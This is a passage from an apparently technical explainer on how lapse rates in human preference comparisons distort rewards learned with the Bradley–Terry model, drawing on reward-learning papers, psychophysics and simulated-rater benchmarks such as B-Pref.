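With λ = 0.05, the loss levels off at −log 0.05, or about 3.0, as it does in the psychophysics fits. The gradient peaks at 0.63 when the rater contradicts a reward gap of about 1.5, and then falls towards zero as the gap grows.

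Bayes' rule explains the fall. At a predicted gap of 5, the probability of the contradicting answer is 5 percentage points from guessing plus 0.6 from attentive judgement, so the chance that a rater who gave it was guessing is 0.05/0.056, or 89%. The gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by the remaining 11%, the chance that the rater was paying attention.

If raters compare the same easy pair many times during training, at a predicted gap of 5, each answer that agrees with the prediction raises the gap slightly and each answer that contradicts it lowers the gap. Balancing one contradicting answer takes 148 agreeing answers under plain Bradley–Terry, but 17 with λ = 0.05. A rater who errs once in 20 easy comparisons would therefore pull the gap well below 5 in the plain model, but not in the modified one.

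The drawback of this protection is that the formula discounts a surprising answer in the same way whether the rater was careless or the network was wrong. If the network is confidently wrong about a pair, the correct answer has less than a hundredth of its usual influence at a gap of 8. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, on behaviour that the network had not seen before, and preferred pairs on which several copies of the network disagreed. Surprising answers to such pairs are more likely than usual to be corrections. The danger is probably small as long as predicted gaps stay moderate, and their penalty on large network weights would tend to keep the gaps moderate.

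Allowing for lapses also complicates the fitting. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the plain loss is convex, so any downhill search ends at the lowest point. The loss with lapses flattens out at large contradicted gaps, which removes this guarantee, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

### What Christiano and colleagues tested

The 10% was one of three modifications to the basic method. For the others, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on resampled data and averaged them, and they held back part of the data to decide how strongly to penalise large weights. They write that early experiments had found all the modifications helpful, and refer readers to a section of ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and see how much performance drops. That section describes six changes:

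- choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement between networks
- training one network instead of several
- collecting all comparisons at the start of training
- dropping the penalty on large weights
- comparing single moments instead of clips, in the robotics tasks only
- fitting the network to true reward totals instead of comparisons

None of these removes the 10%, so the paper contains no evidence on whether it helped.

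An ablation of the same kind would not have shown how much it helps to allow for lapses when raters do make them. All six ablations used synthetic labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. For such a rater λ is exactly 0, so removing the 10% could only have shown any harm from assuming lapses that never happen.

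Only the experiments with human labels could have shown a benefit from assuming a 10% error rate, and Christiano and colleagues report no human run without that assumption. In the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in two tasks. In one, contractors had instructions to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. In the other, the driving game Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the game's own score gives a beginner little guidance.

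Christiano and colleagues suggest three explanations for the shortfall on Atari: rater errors, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling that left too many labels on similar situations. Lapses alone could account for a good part of the shortfall, because a label that is wrong 5% of the time carries at most 71% as much information as one that is always right. But errors on close pairs would have a similar effect, and each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs. These comparisons therefore can't be used to estimate λ.

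### Fitting the rate to human answers

Knox and colleagues made the error rate a free parameter in 2022. They mainly studied a different assumption of reward learning, about which features of a clip people judge, but in an appendix they tested whether including a constant chance of a random answer improves predictions of human choices.

Their subjects, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned a driving game on a ten-by-ten grid. A delivery van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each move costs one dollar, or two on brick. Coins are worth a dollar and roadblocks cost one. After practising, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move drives and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

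Since the experimenters had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the gap for every pair. They were in the position of a psychophysicist who knows the contrast of each pattern, which ought to make lapses easier to estimate than in ordinary reward learning. They still needed a theory of which gap people respond to, and compared three:

- Partial return adds up the dollars earned or lost during the drive. Christiano and colleagues used this rule, and so did most later work.
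- Regret measures how far the drive falls short of the best possible driving, and so also takes into account where the van starts and where it ends up.
- The logistic linear model gives separate weights to the starting position, the dollars collected and the final position, and fits all three weights to the data.

Partial return and regret disagree when one car is heading straight for a wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes the same crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because it has lost nothing so far, while regret favours the second.

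Knox and colleagues added a lapse probability q to each model. To keep q between 0 and 1, they wrote it as σ(c) and fitted c. They started the fits from q = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the best result. To guard against overfitting, they used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting each model to nine tenths of the 1,812 preferences and measuring the average loss on the remaining tenth, until every tenth had served as the test set.

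| Preference model | Test loss without lapses | Test loss with fitted q |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | – |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Logistic linear | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Adding the lapse term left every loss unchanged to three decimal places, so any gain in log-likelihood over the 1,812 answers must have been less than about 2. Knox and colleagues call this surprising and leave the term out of the rest of their analysis. By contrast, changing the preference model from partial return to regret lowered the average loss by 0.047, a log-likelihood gain of 85.

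### Why the extra parameter changed nothing

The most obvious possible explanation is how Knox and colleagues selected their subjects. They collected data from 143 people and kept 50. They dropped 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the game's rules. Of the 85 who passed, they dropped 35 for preferring, even once, a drive that hit a sheep over one that did not. They reasonably took such an answer as a sign of poor understanding or inattention, but psychophysicists use wrong answers to very easy questions to measure lapses.

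Take a rater who understands the game perfectly and has λ = 0.05, the value implied by the 2017 assumption. If this rater sees ten pairs in which exactly one van hits a sheep, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or 0.60. The filter therefore removes the rater with probability 0.40. With five such pairs the probability is 0.23, and with twenty it is 0.64. (The filter actually removed 35 of 85 people, or 41%, but this is no evidence for λ = 0.05, because some of them had probably misunderstood the game.)

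The filter removes careless people and, worse, the clearest evidence of lapses. Collisions cost 50 dollars in a game where most other events cost one or two, so collision pairs lie at the far end of the curve, where lapses are easiest to recognise. The filter removes anyone who gets one of these pairs wrong, so the filtered data show a residual error rate of exactly zero on them, whatever the subjects' true λ. A rater with λ = 0.05 who happens to get all ten right stays in the data and presumably goes on lapsing at the same rate on other pairs.

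Lapses are much harder to detect on comparisons without an obvious answer. If an attentive rater gets a comparison right 70% of the time, a 10% chance of guessing lowers this to 68%, and a model that ignores lapses and predicts 70% has an average loss only 0.0009 higher than one that predicts 68%. If an attentive rater is right 99% of the time, guessing lowers this to 94.1%, and ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.057, about sixty times as much. The best model's loss of 0.548 is not far below the coin flip's 0.693, which suggests that many of the answers were hard to predict. Answers of "same" contribute to this, since no model can achieve a loss below 0.693 on them. Knox and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many pairs on which the partial return and regret models disagree, to tell the two apart, rather than looking for pairs with an obvious answer.

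Some easy pairs did not go through the filter. In a second round of data collection, Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one drive ended the game and the other did not. When the van ends the game by reaching its destination, partial return predicts a very strong preference for that drive, and the sheep rule does not apply. About 32 pairs of the 99% kind would be enough for q = 0.10 to change the third decimal of the loss, at least before the rest of the curve adjusts. The partial-return model gained nothing, which is therefore mild evidence against a high lapse rate among the 50 remaining subjects. The evidence would be stronger if Knox and colleagues had reported the number of such pairs or the fitted values of q. A fit that started at q = 0.01 and stayed there would have produced nearly the same losses as one that went to zero.

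The null result suggests only that a constant chance of guessing did not help to predict choices after strict screening, in short sessions with paid subjects who had practised the task. It doesn't show that people don't lapse, since the screening had removed the clearest examples. It is also weak evidence about the 2017 contractors, who worked through far more pairs. A follow-up could fit q to all 85 people who passed the comprehension test, before applying the sheep rule. If the fitted rate were still zero, the explanation offered here would be wrong.

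Even a fair test of prediction would not show whether λ matters for the reward. In the psychophysics example with 3,000 trials, two curves with clearly different slopes predicted almost the same answers. Knox and colleagues used the true reward throughout this test and fitted only a few numbers on top of it. In practice, a developer has to learn the reward from the same answers, and a flexible network can accommodate an error in many more ways than a single scaling factor can.

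The experiment establishes that a wrong theory of what people judge can do more damage than a missing lapse term. In the logistic linear model, subjects gave the starting position about half the weight that the regret model assumes. A developer who calculates the gap incorrectly will see confident predictions fail and may blame careless raters.

### Fixed rates in the code and papers of 2025 and 2026

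The open-source library imitation implements the method of Christiano and colleagues but turns off the 2017 error rate by default. In the source code of its *preference comparisons* module, q is a setting called noise_prob with a default of 0.0, and training does not adjust it. Anyone who keeps the default gets plain Bradley–Terry instead of the 2017 model. The only limit on the loss is then a safeguard against numerical overflow, which cuts off reward gaps at 50, so a single wrong answer can add 50 to the total, compared with at most 3 under the 2017 formula. The default is sensible for the library as it stands, because according to its documentation imitation currently offers only synthetic preferences, but it would be a poor default for human preferences.

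Textbook treatments also leave out lapses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the plain Bradley–Terry loss as the standard way to train a reward model. It does note that one of the model's assumptions is that individual annotators have no effect, and that such assumptions often fail in practice.

Constant error rates are still common in experiments with simulated raters, where the experimenter sets the rate. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, flips the answers of an otherwise perfect rater with probability λ = 0.1 or 0.15. This is equivalent to answering at random on 20% or 30% of comparisons, two or three times the 2017 rate. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) also flips answers at a fixed rate, after adding four other kinds of imperfection. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier methods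 for handling wrong labels did well in tests where every label had the same chance of being flipped.

Other simulations have no lapses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes its simulated rater less reliable by dividing every reward gap by a temperature, which is equivalent to lowering β. If the rater gets a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. The method being tested performs worse with the less reliable rater. But such a rater still almost never errs on very easy pairs, so a method could pass this test and still be vulnerable to lapses.

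Most researchers who estimate error rates no longer assume a single constant. Liu and colleagues use the 2017 formula but give each annotator a separate probability of paying attention. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each comparison from its content. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets sensitivity vary between comparisons, because some differences are large but hard to notice. Xing also proves that choices alone cannot in general separate the reward from the rater's attention, so a more flexible error model needs information beyond the choices.

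Researchers who run experiments with people still usually deal with careless participants by removing them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) needs no error rate in part of its analysis, because it counts how often a noiseless version of each preference model predicts the human choice. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which Knox co-wrote, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues use preference models with a sensitivity parameter but no lapse term. They asked people to compare videos of a self-driving car and included two catch questions, in which one car drove normally and the other hit a guardrail or ran a red light. They removed everyone who did not strongly prefer the good driving with extreme confidence. This and other quality checks reduced the number of participants from 259 to 146.

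Filtering of this kind protects an analysis from the worst raters, but it discards information that could help estimate λ. Two catch questions per person are too few to estimate an individual's λ well, but the 518 answers from 259 people are enough to estimate an average λ of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.01, as long as the estimate includes the people who failed.

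## How a wrong error rate distorts the inferred reward

If raters lapse and the developer's model contains no lapses, fitting the model changes the inferred rewards to account for the raters' wrong answers. A numerical example shows the main effects. The raters have β = 1 and λ = 0.05, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the developer fits the plain Bradley–Terry model, which sets λ to 0. Each pair has so many answers that sampling error is negligible.

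At a true gap of 5, these raters choose the better option with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(5), or 94.4%. The plain model can produce 94.4% in only one way, with a gap of log(0.944/0.056) = 2.82. In general,

inferred gap = log[P / (1 − P)], where P = λ + (1 − 2λ)σ(Δr)

| True gap | Raters choosing the better option | Inferred gap | Inferred as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 0.45 | 90% |
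| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 84% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 76% |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 56% |
| 8 | 94.97% | 2.94 | 37% |

However large the true gap, P stays below 0.95, so no inferred gap can exceed log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

Small gaps in reward shrink by about a tenth, while a gap of 8 shrinks by almost two thirds. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do no harm, because the unit of reward is arbitrary. The plain model infers the size of a gap entirely from how often raters get the comparison wrong. At a gap of 5, attentive raters would err 0.7% of the time, but lapses raise this to 5.6%, so most of the errors that determine the inferred gap have nothing to do with the options.

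### When the order reverses

Suppose item X is 5 above a reference item, and raters compare the two directly. Item Y is 4 above the reference, but raters never compare it with the reference directly. Instead, three intermediate items link the two in four steps of 1. The fit puts X at 2.82 and Y at 4 × 0.885 = 3.54. It ranks Y above X, although X is better by 1 and the majority of raters was right about each pair they compared.

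Chains of shared items are common in sports leagues but less so in language-model training, where, as Sun and colleagues point out, raters usually compare each reply with only one other. There, comparisons are linked by features that the replies share. Suppose correct facts are worth 5, each of four points of style is worth 1, and the two replies in every training pair differ in only one of these respects. The fitted reward is then 2.82 for correct facts and 3.54 for all four points of style together. A wrong answer with all four points of style therefore scores higher than a correct answer with none, and further training would push the language model towards style.

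A few direct comparisons between X and Y restore the correct order. If raters compare X with Y as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the best fit puts X at 3.69 and Y at 2.95. A twelfth as many direct comparisons would be enough to make the two rewards equal. When raters compare every possible pair equally often, a constant λ can't reverse the order, because the best fit matches each item's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and a better item still wins more often when all raters lapse at the same rate. The order can therefore be reversed when the data are sparse and some reward differences are covered only by comparisons between items far apart in reward, and others only by a series of comparisons between items close in reward.

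### When choices under risk reverse

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as the order of the rewards. For example, a 25% chance of losing 5 is worse than a sure loss of 1, because the average loss is 1.25. After compression, the gamble's average loss becomes 0.25 × 2.82 = 0.71 and the sure loss becomes 0.89, so a system trained on these rewards would choose the gamble. It would make the wrong choice whenever the chance of the bad outcome was between 20% and 31%.

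The range widens as the bad outcome gets worse. An outcome 50 worse than the reference also gets a fitted gap of 2.94, so the system would accept a 30% chance of it to avoid a sure loss of 1, when anything above 2% is too much. Nobody could measure a gap of 50 from comparisons even without lapses, because attentive raters would never choose the worse outcome. Without lapses, though, the fitted gap would keep growing for as long as training continued, and the system would tend to be too cautious instead of too bold, as it is with lapses.

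An argument by Sun and colleagues suggests that the practical damage is limited. To pick the best of several finished replies, a developer only needs a reward model that ranks them correctly, so any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order does no harm. Compression preserves the order if every reply's reward comes from a comparison with the same reference. The argument does not cover chains of comparisons or averages over uncertain outcomes.

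It also doesn't quite cover the usual way of training a language model on a reward. In Liu and colleagues' description, the developer maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under the best solution, the probability of each reply is its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and differ by 5 in reward, with τ = 1. The trained model gives the worse reply 0.7% of the time with the true reward and 5.6% with the compressed reward. The second figure is exactly how often the raters chose that reply, so the model has in effect learned to copy their lapses. With a much weaker penalty, such as τ = 0.1,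 both figures are negligible and the compression does no harm here.

### Assuming lapses that never happen

Suppose that raters never lapse but the developer assumes λ = 0.05. If the true gap is Δr, the inferred gap d solves 0.05 + 0.9σ(d) = σ(Δr). A true gap of 1 becomes 1.13, a gap of 2 becomes 2.49 and a gap of 2.9 becomes 6.0. At a gap of 3, raters choose the better option 95.3% of the time, which is more than the assumed ceiling of 95%, so the likelihood keeps rising as d grows and no finite value maximises it.

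In practice the fitted gap grows very slowly. For a true gap of 3, the average upward pull on the fitted gap is 0.41 at the start of training and 0.001 by the time the fitted gap reaches 5. The length of training and the penalty on large network weights then determine where it stops, and the raters' answers have little further effect. The order can also go wrong in the opposite direction from before. The inferred reward of an item 3 above the reference, compared with it directly, has no upper limit, while that of an item 4 above the reference, linked to it by four steps of 1, comes out at 4.54.

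Most developers who include a lapse rate will misestimate it by less than 0.05. The next table is again for raters with a true λ of 0.05, and shows how the two reversals depend on the λ the developer assumes.

| Assumed λ | X (true 5, direct) | Y (true 4, in four steps) | Cost of a 25% chance of losing 5 | Cost of a sure loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 3.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 3.24 | 3.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
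| 0.04 | 4.03 | 3.90 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | no limit | 4.11 | no limit | 1.03 |

An assumed λ of 0.02 is better than 0 but still reverses both choices. At 0.04 both choices come out right, although the inferred value of X is still a fifth too low, and at 0.06 that value has no limit. Wichmann and Hill found that a fixed λ works only if it is within about 0.01 of the true value, and this seems to hold roughly here.

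In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend erring towards a lower sensitivity β, which treats the rater as less reliable. They simulated people in small grid worlds who gave demonstrations, comparisons or commands to stop, and inferred the reward with β fixed at 1, with β fitted to earlier answers, and with the true β. Fixing β at 1 did much worse than the other two methods when people were noisier than that value implied, but did little harm when they were more reliable. Their explanation is that a wrong choice at a gap g multiplies the likelihood of the true reward by at most e^(−βg), where β is the assumed value, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward when the assumed β is high.

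The recommendation applies to λ only if something limits the reward gaps. Ghosal and colleagues chose among 1,000 candidate rewards on a fixed grid, which kept the gaps bounded. A developer who deliberately assumes a high λ needs a similar bound, such as a strong penalty on large rewards.

### The gap comes from the same answers

A psychophysicist who ignores lapses gets the slope wrong but can detect the problem, because they know the strength of every stimulus. Suppose a vision experiment uses the same numbers, with half the trials at strength 1 and half at strength 5, a true slope of 1, and λ = 0.05. With λ fixed at 0, the best-fitting slope is 0.61. This curve predicts 64.9% correct at strength 1 and 95.6% at strength 5, while the observer scores 70.8% and 94.4%. No slope can match both scores when λ is 0, and a plot of the data would show the mismatch.

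In reward learning, the two gaps are unknown and can be fitted separately. Gaps of 0.89 and 2.82 absorb the effect of the lapses and reproduce both scores exactly, so testing how well the model predicts these answers could not reveal a problem.

A flexible network can also fit individual lapses. Suppose a rater compares 20 different pairs once each, every pair has a true reward gap of 5, and the rater lapses on one pair and picks the worse option. A model that scores all 20 pairs by one shared feature has to treat the odd answer as noise, but a large enough network can use something peculiar to that pair to give the worse option the higher reward. Stopping training early and penalising large weights make this less likely, but they also make it harder for the network to learn genuine exceptions.

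Overlapping comparisons restore some of the lost information, because rewards must add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. Xing's exact criterion is that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the running case, the log odds for the five steps of 1 from the reference through Y to X add up to 4.43, while the direct comparison gives 2.82. If the plain model were right, raters would err on about 1.2% of direct comparisons, but they actually err on 5.6%. A few hundred answers would be enough to detect the difference.

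Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses the same additivity to avoid assuming a curve. The choice probability may be any increasing function of the reward gap, which includes the curve with lapses over a limited range of gaps. He proves that the data can still determine the rewards, up to their zero point and unit, if they cover linked triples (A against B, B against C and A against C) with a rich enough range of gaps. Without such coverage, different curves paired with different reward gaps can fit the data equally well.

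Another solution is to make the gap known, as psychophysicists do. Ghosal and colleagues assign people a reward to pursue and fit β to their choices. Their simulations use four rewards and five answers for each. In a study with seven people, the fitted β helped with demonstrations, which a slippery control interface made difficult. It made no difference for comparisons, because people got nearly all of them right. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to put a reward "into a human's head", and it surely is hard for judgements of long texts.

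Xing's reanalysis of a perceptual experiment by Tavares and colleagues illustrates how much it helps to know the true gap between two options. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, Xing knew the gaps and could measure each person's sensitivity, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference. The least sensitive participant would choose correctly 79% of the time at a gap of three steps, and the most sensitive would do equally well at half a step. Someone who saw only the choices could not distinguish these two cases. Response times would help, since participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

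### What a wrong preference model converges to

Collecting more answers does not correct a wrong model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data, so pairs that raters compare often count for more. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected as well as on what raters prefer, which is why a few direct comparisons of X and Y moved X from 2.82 to 3.69.

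To check this, Pukdee and colleagues constructed two sets of artificial preferences, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and one that did not. Both sets had the same closest Bradley–Terry reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached this common target in both cases, and the typical distance fell by more than half, so watching the reward converge would not have distinguished the two sets. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the set that did not.

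When attention varies from pair to pair, the inferred order can reverse even if raters compare all pairs equally often. In an example by Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages over both are subtle. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for small ε. Most raters choose correctly on each pair, yet the fit gives A a reward of about 2.7ε and B about 3.3ε, because B's easy wins over C outweigh its narrow losses to A. A constant lapse rate could not cause this reversal, because it affects all pairs with the same reward gap equally.

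Real votes show a mild violation of this kind. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous replies. Loops that no single reward can represent accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% (p = 0.008). This excess is no longer clearly significant when ties count as half a win for each side. The best Bradley–Terry fit loses only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss is noise. The votes also come from different users and prompts, and pooling them can itself create loops.

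This dataset is of little use for studying lapses in particular. Its largest log odds are around 1.8, and at a λ of 0.05 all gaps up to that size shrink by 10% to 17%, which is nearly uniform. Lapses distort lopsided comparisons the most, and a leaderboard of competing language models contains few of those.

Simulations confirm that the wrong curve can lead to worse behaviour after training. Kallus generated 1,000 preference pairs per run from a curve with an adjustable departure from the logistic, and trained policies on them with several methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model and assumes the logistic curve, did well when that assumption held and got steadily worse as the curve departed from it. A method that estimates the curve during training did best throughout. But his curve departs from the logistic in the middle.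 In its most distorted form, simulated raters choose the better option only 56% of the time at a gap of 1, but almost always at a gap of 3. Lapses distort the ends of the curve instead, so the experiment supports the general warning but doesn't measure the effect of omitting λ.

Some reported biases are less serious because they only change the unit of reward. In simulations for *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), the Bradley–Terry estimate of one item's merit was off by more than 0.16 when the noise did not follow the standard logistic distribution, while a method without that assumption had almost no bias. But one of the noise distributions that produced this error was a logistic with a smaller spread, which is equivalent to a rater with a higher β and so only rescales the reward.

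### How much a small modelling error can matter

The most general results concern demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and a program infers the reward from the actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the person can still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, the paper constructs a true demonstrator who differs from the assumed one by an arbitrarily small KL divergence and for whom every observed action was the most likely one. The squared error in the inferred reward still exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

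The construction concentrates the difference between the assumed and true models around the observed data. In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, the reward depends on a parameter θ, and only one action is observed. The true demonstrator behaves as assumed unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, actions in a tiny interval around the observed one become a billion times as likely. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator almost never chooses an action in it, so the two models barely differ. But the observed action does lie in it, and anyone who knew the true model would conclude that θ is below 0.001. Under the assumed model, the observation does not support that conclusion. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice.

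A comparison has only two possible answers, so a large discrepancy between models can't be confined to a narrow interval of answers. But the ceiling on choice probabilities creates a similar problem, because near certainty a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward. Suppose λ is 0.001 and the developer assumes it is 0. With unlimited data, the developer will infer a reward gap of 6.9 when the true gap is 12, even though the two models' choice probabilities at a gap of 12 differ by a KL divergence of only 0.004.

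Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under an extra condition. They require the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises must not become more attractive again as it rises further. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour

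The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

The model with lapses doesn't meet this condition, because its loss is not convex, as the condition requires when a comparison counts as a demonstration with two possible actions. Even if the guarantee applied, it would be weak. For the plain model with gaps of up to 5, c is 0.0066, so the factor 2/c is about 300. At a gap of 5, the divergence is 0.071, so the bound on the squared error is 21, while the actual squared error is 4.7.

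Hong and colleagues found no sign of the worst case in their experiments. In grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or were still learning to play. They also recorded ten people playing a version of the game. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell. In each experiment, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. This leaves far less room for compensating errors than a reward model for text, which has thousands of features.

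Assuming the wrong kind of error can distort the inferred reward more than assuming the wrong amount of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with systematic biases and inferred their rewards as if they were merely noisy. The results were sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A program that models this person as noisy but far-sighted infers that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength.

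That is encouraging for lapse models, but the right type of correction was not enough in the running case, where assuming a λ of 0.02 still left both decisions reversed. Chan and colleagues judged success by the probability given to the true reward, which can rise a good deal before any particular decision changes.

They also found that a demonstrator with a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. Similarly, comparisons from a rater who never made mistakes would reveal only which option is better, while ordinary errors on close pairs also reveal by how much. This benefit depends on separating those errors from lapses.

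Comparisons avoid one source of error that affects demonstrations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examined what happens when a program is wrong about which options a person considered. A shopper may buy an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one, and a program that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the worst cases the paper simulated with demonstrations, the program drew the opposite of the right conclusion. In a comparison, the developer knows which two options were on the screen, but may not know whether the rater read both closely enough to compare them.

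## Simulated raters who flip their answers in control tasks

In simulated robot tasks, experimenters can score the trained behaviour with the true reward, so they can test whether wrong answers harm that behaviour as well as the inferred reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for such tests. Its raters are short programs that have access to the true reward and make errors of a chosen kind. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these raters to model human mistakes, with flip rates of 10% and 20%.

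### How the simulated rater answers

The program compares two clips of a robot's behaviour, each 50 time steps long in the walking tasks and 25 in the robot-arm tasks. It works in four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward in each clip and skips the pair if even the better total is below a threshold.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it declares a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip.
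3. Otherwise it draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry model with sensitivity β. At this point it can give recent moments more weight, like a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. If each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.9, the last ten of 50 steps carry 65% of the total.
4. It reverses the choice with probability ε, which is the residual error rate λ.

Lee and colleagues simulated one imperfection at a time. Their "Mistake" rater always identifies the better clip and then flips 10% of its answers, so λ is 0.10, twice the value that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Their "Stoc" rater has β = 1 and never flips its answers.

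The benchmark has two walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot, and two tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The walking tasks allow 500 to 2,000 comparisons and the arm tasks 10,000 or 20,000. PEBBLE, also from 2021, was the stronger of the two methods that Lee and colleagues tested. A robot trained with PEBBLE first explores without feedback and then learns from comparisons. Each new reward model re-scores all the robot's past experience. PEBBLE fits the plain Bradley–Terry model, so it assumes λ = 0.

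### What the flips cost

Lee and colleagues found that both methods often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc raters, but they show the returns only in graphs. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE and for its own method, also called RIME, which tries to filter out wrong answers. Each figure is an average of five runs. The figures for Walker and Quadruped are returns out of a possible 1,000, and those for the arm tasks are success rates.

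| Task and number of comparisons | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | RIME | 100% | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |
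| | RIME | 56% | 47% | 41% | 2% |

Cheng and colleagues cite B-Pref as evidence that flipping 10% of answers can dramatically degrade performance. In their own figures, it does so on Quadruped, where PEBBLE loses more than half its return. But PEBBLE loses only 15% of its return on Walker, and its success rate falls by only seven percentage points on Button Press. Its success rate hardly changes on Hammer, which it seldom solved even without flips. Flipping 20% of answers causes severe losses on almost every task.

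Flips lower performance partly because they reduce the information in the rater's answers. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 53% as much information as one that is always right. This falls to 28% at a 20% flip rate and 12% at 30%, so 500 comparisons with 30% flips carry at most as much information as 59 correct ones. PEBBLE's returns on Walker follow this measure fairly well. It returned 656 with 1,000 comparisons and 20% flips, and 749 with 500 comparisons and 10% flips. Both sets carry about the same information, at most that of 278 correct comparisons in the first case.

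The same calculation fails on Button Press. It predicts that 10,000 comparisons with 10% flips are worth about as much as 20,000 with 20% flips, but PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with the first and 26% with the second, probably because the network was fitting the flipped answers. The plain loss gives a surprising answer nearly full weight. The Mistake rater's correct answers are perfectly consistent, so they keep pushing the predicted gaps up, which makes each flip more surprising during training.

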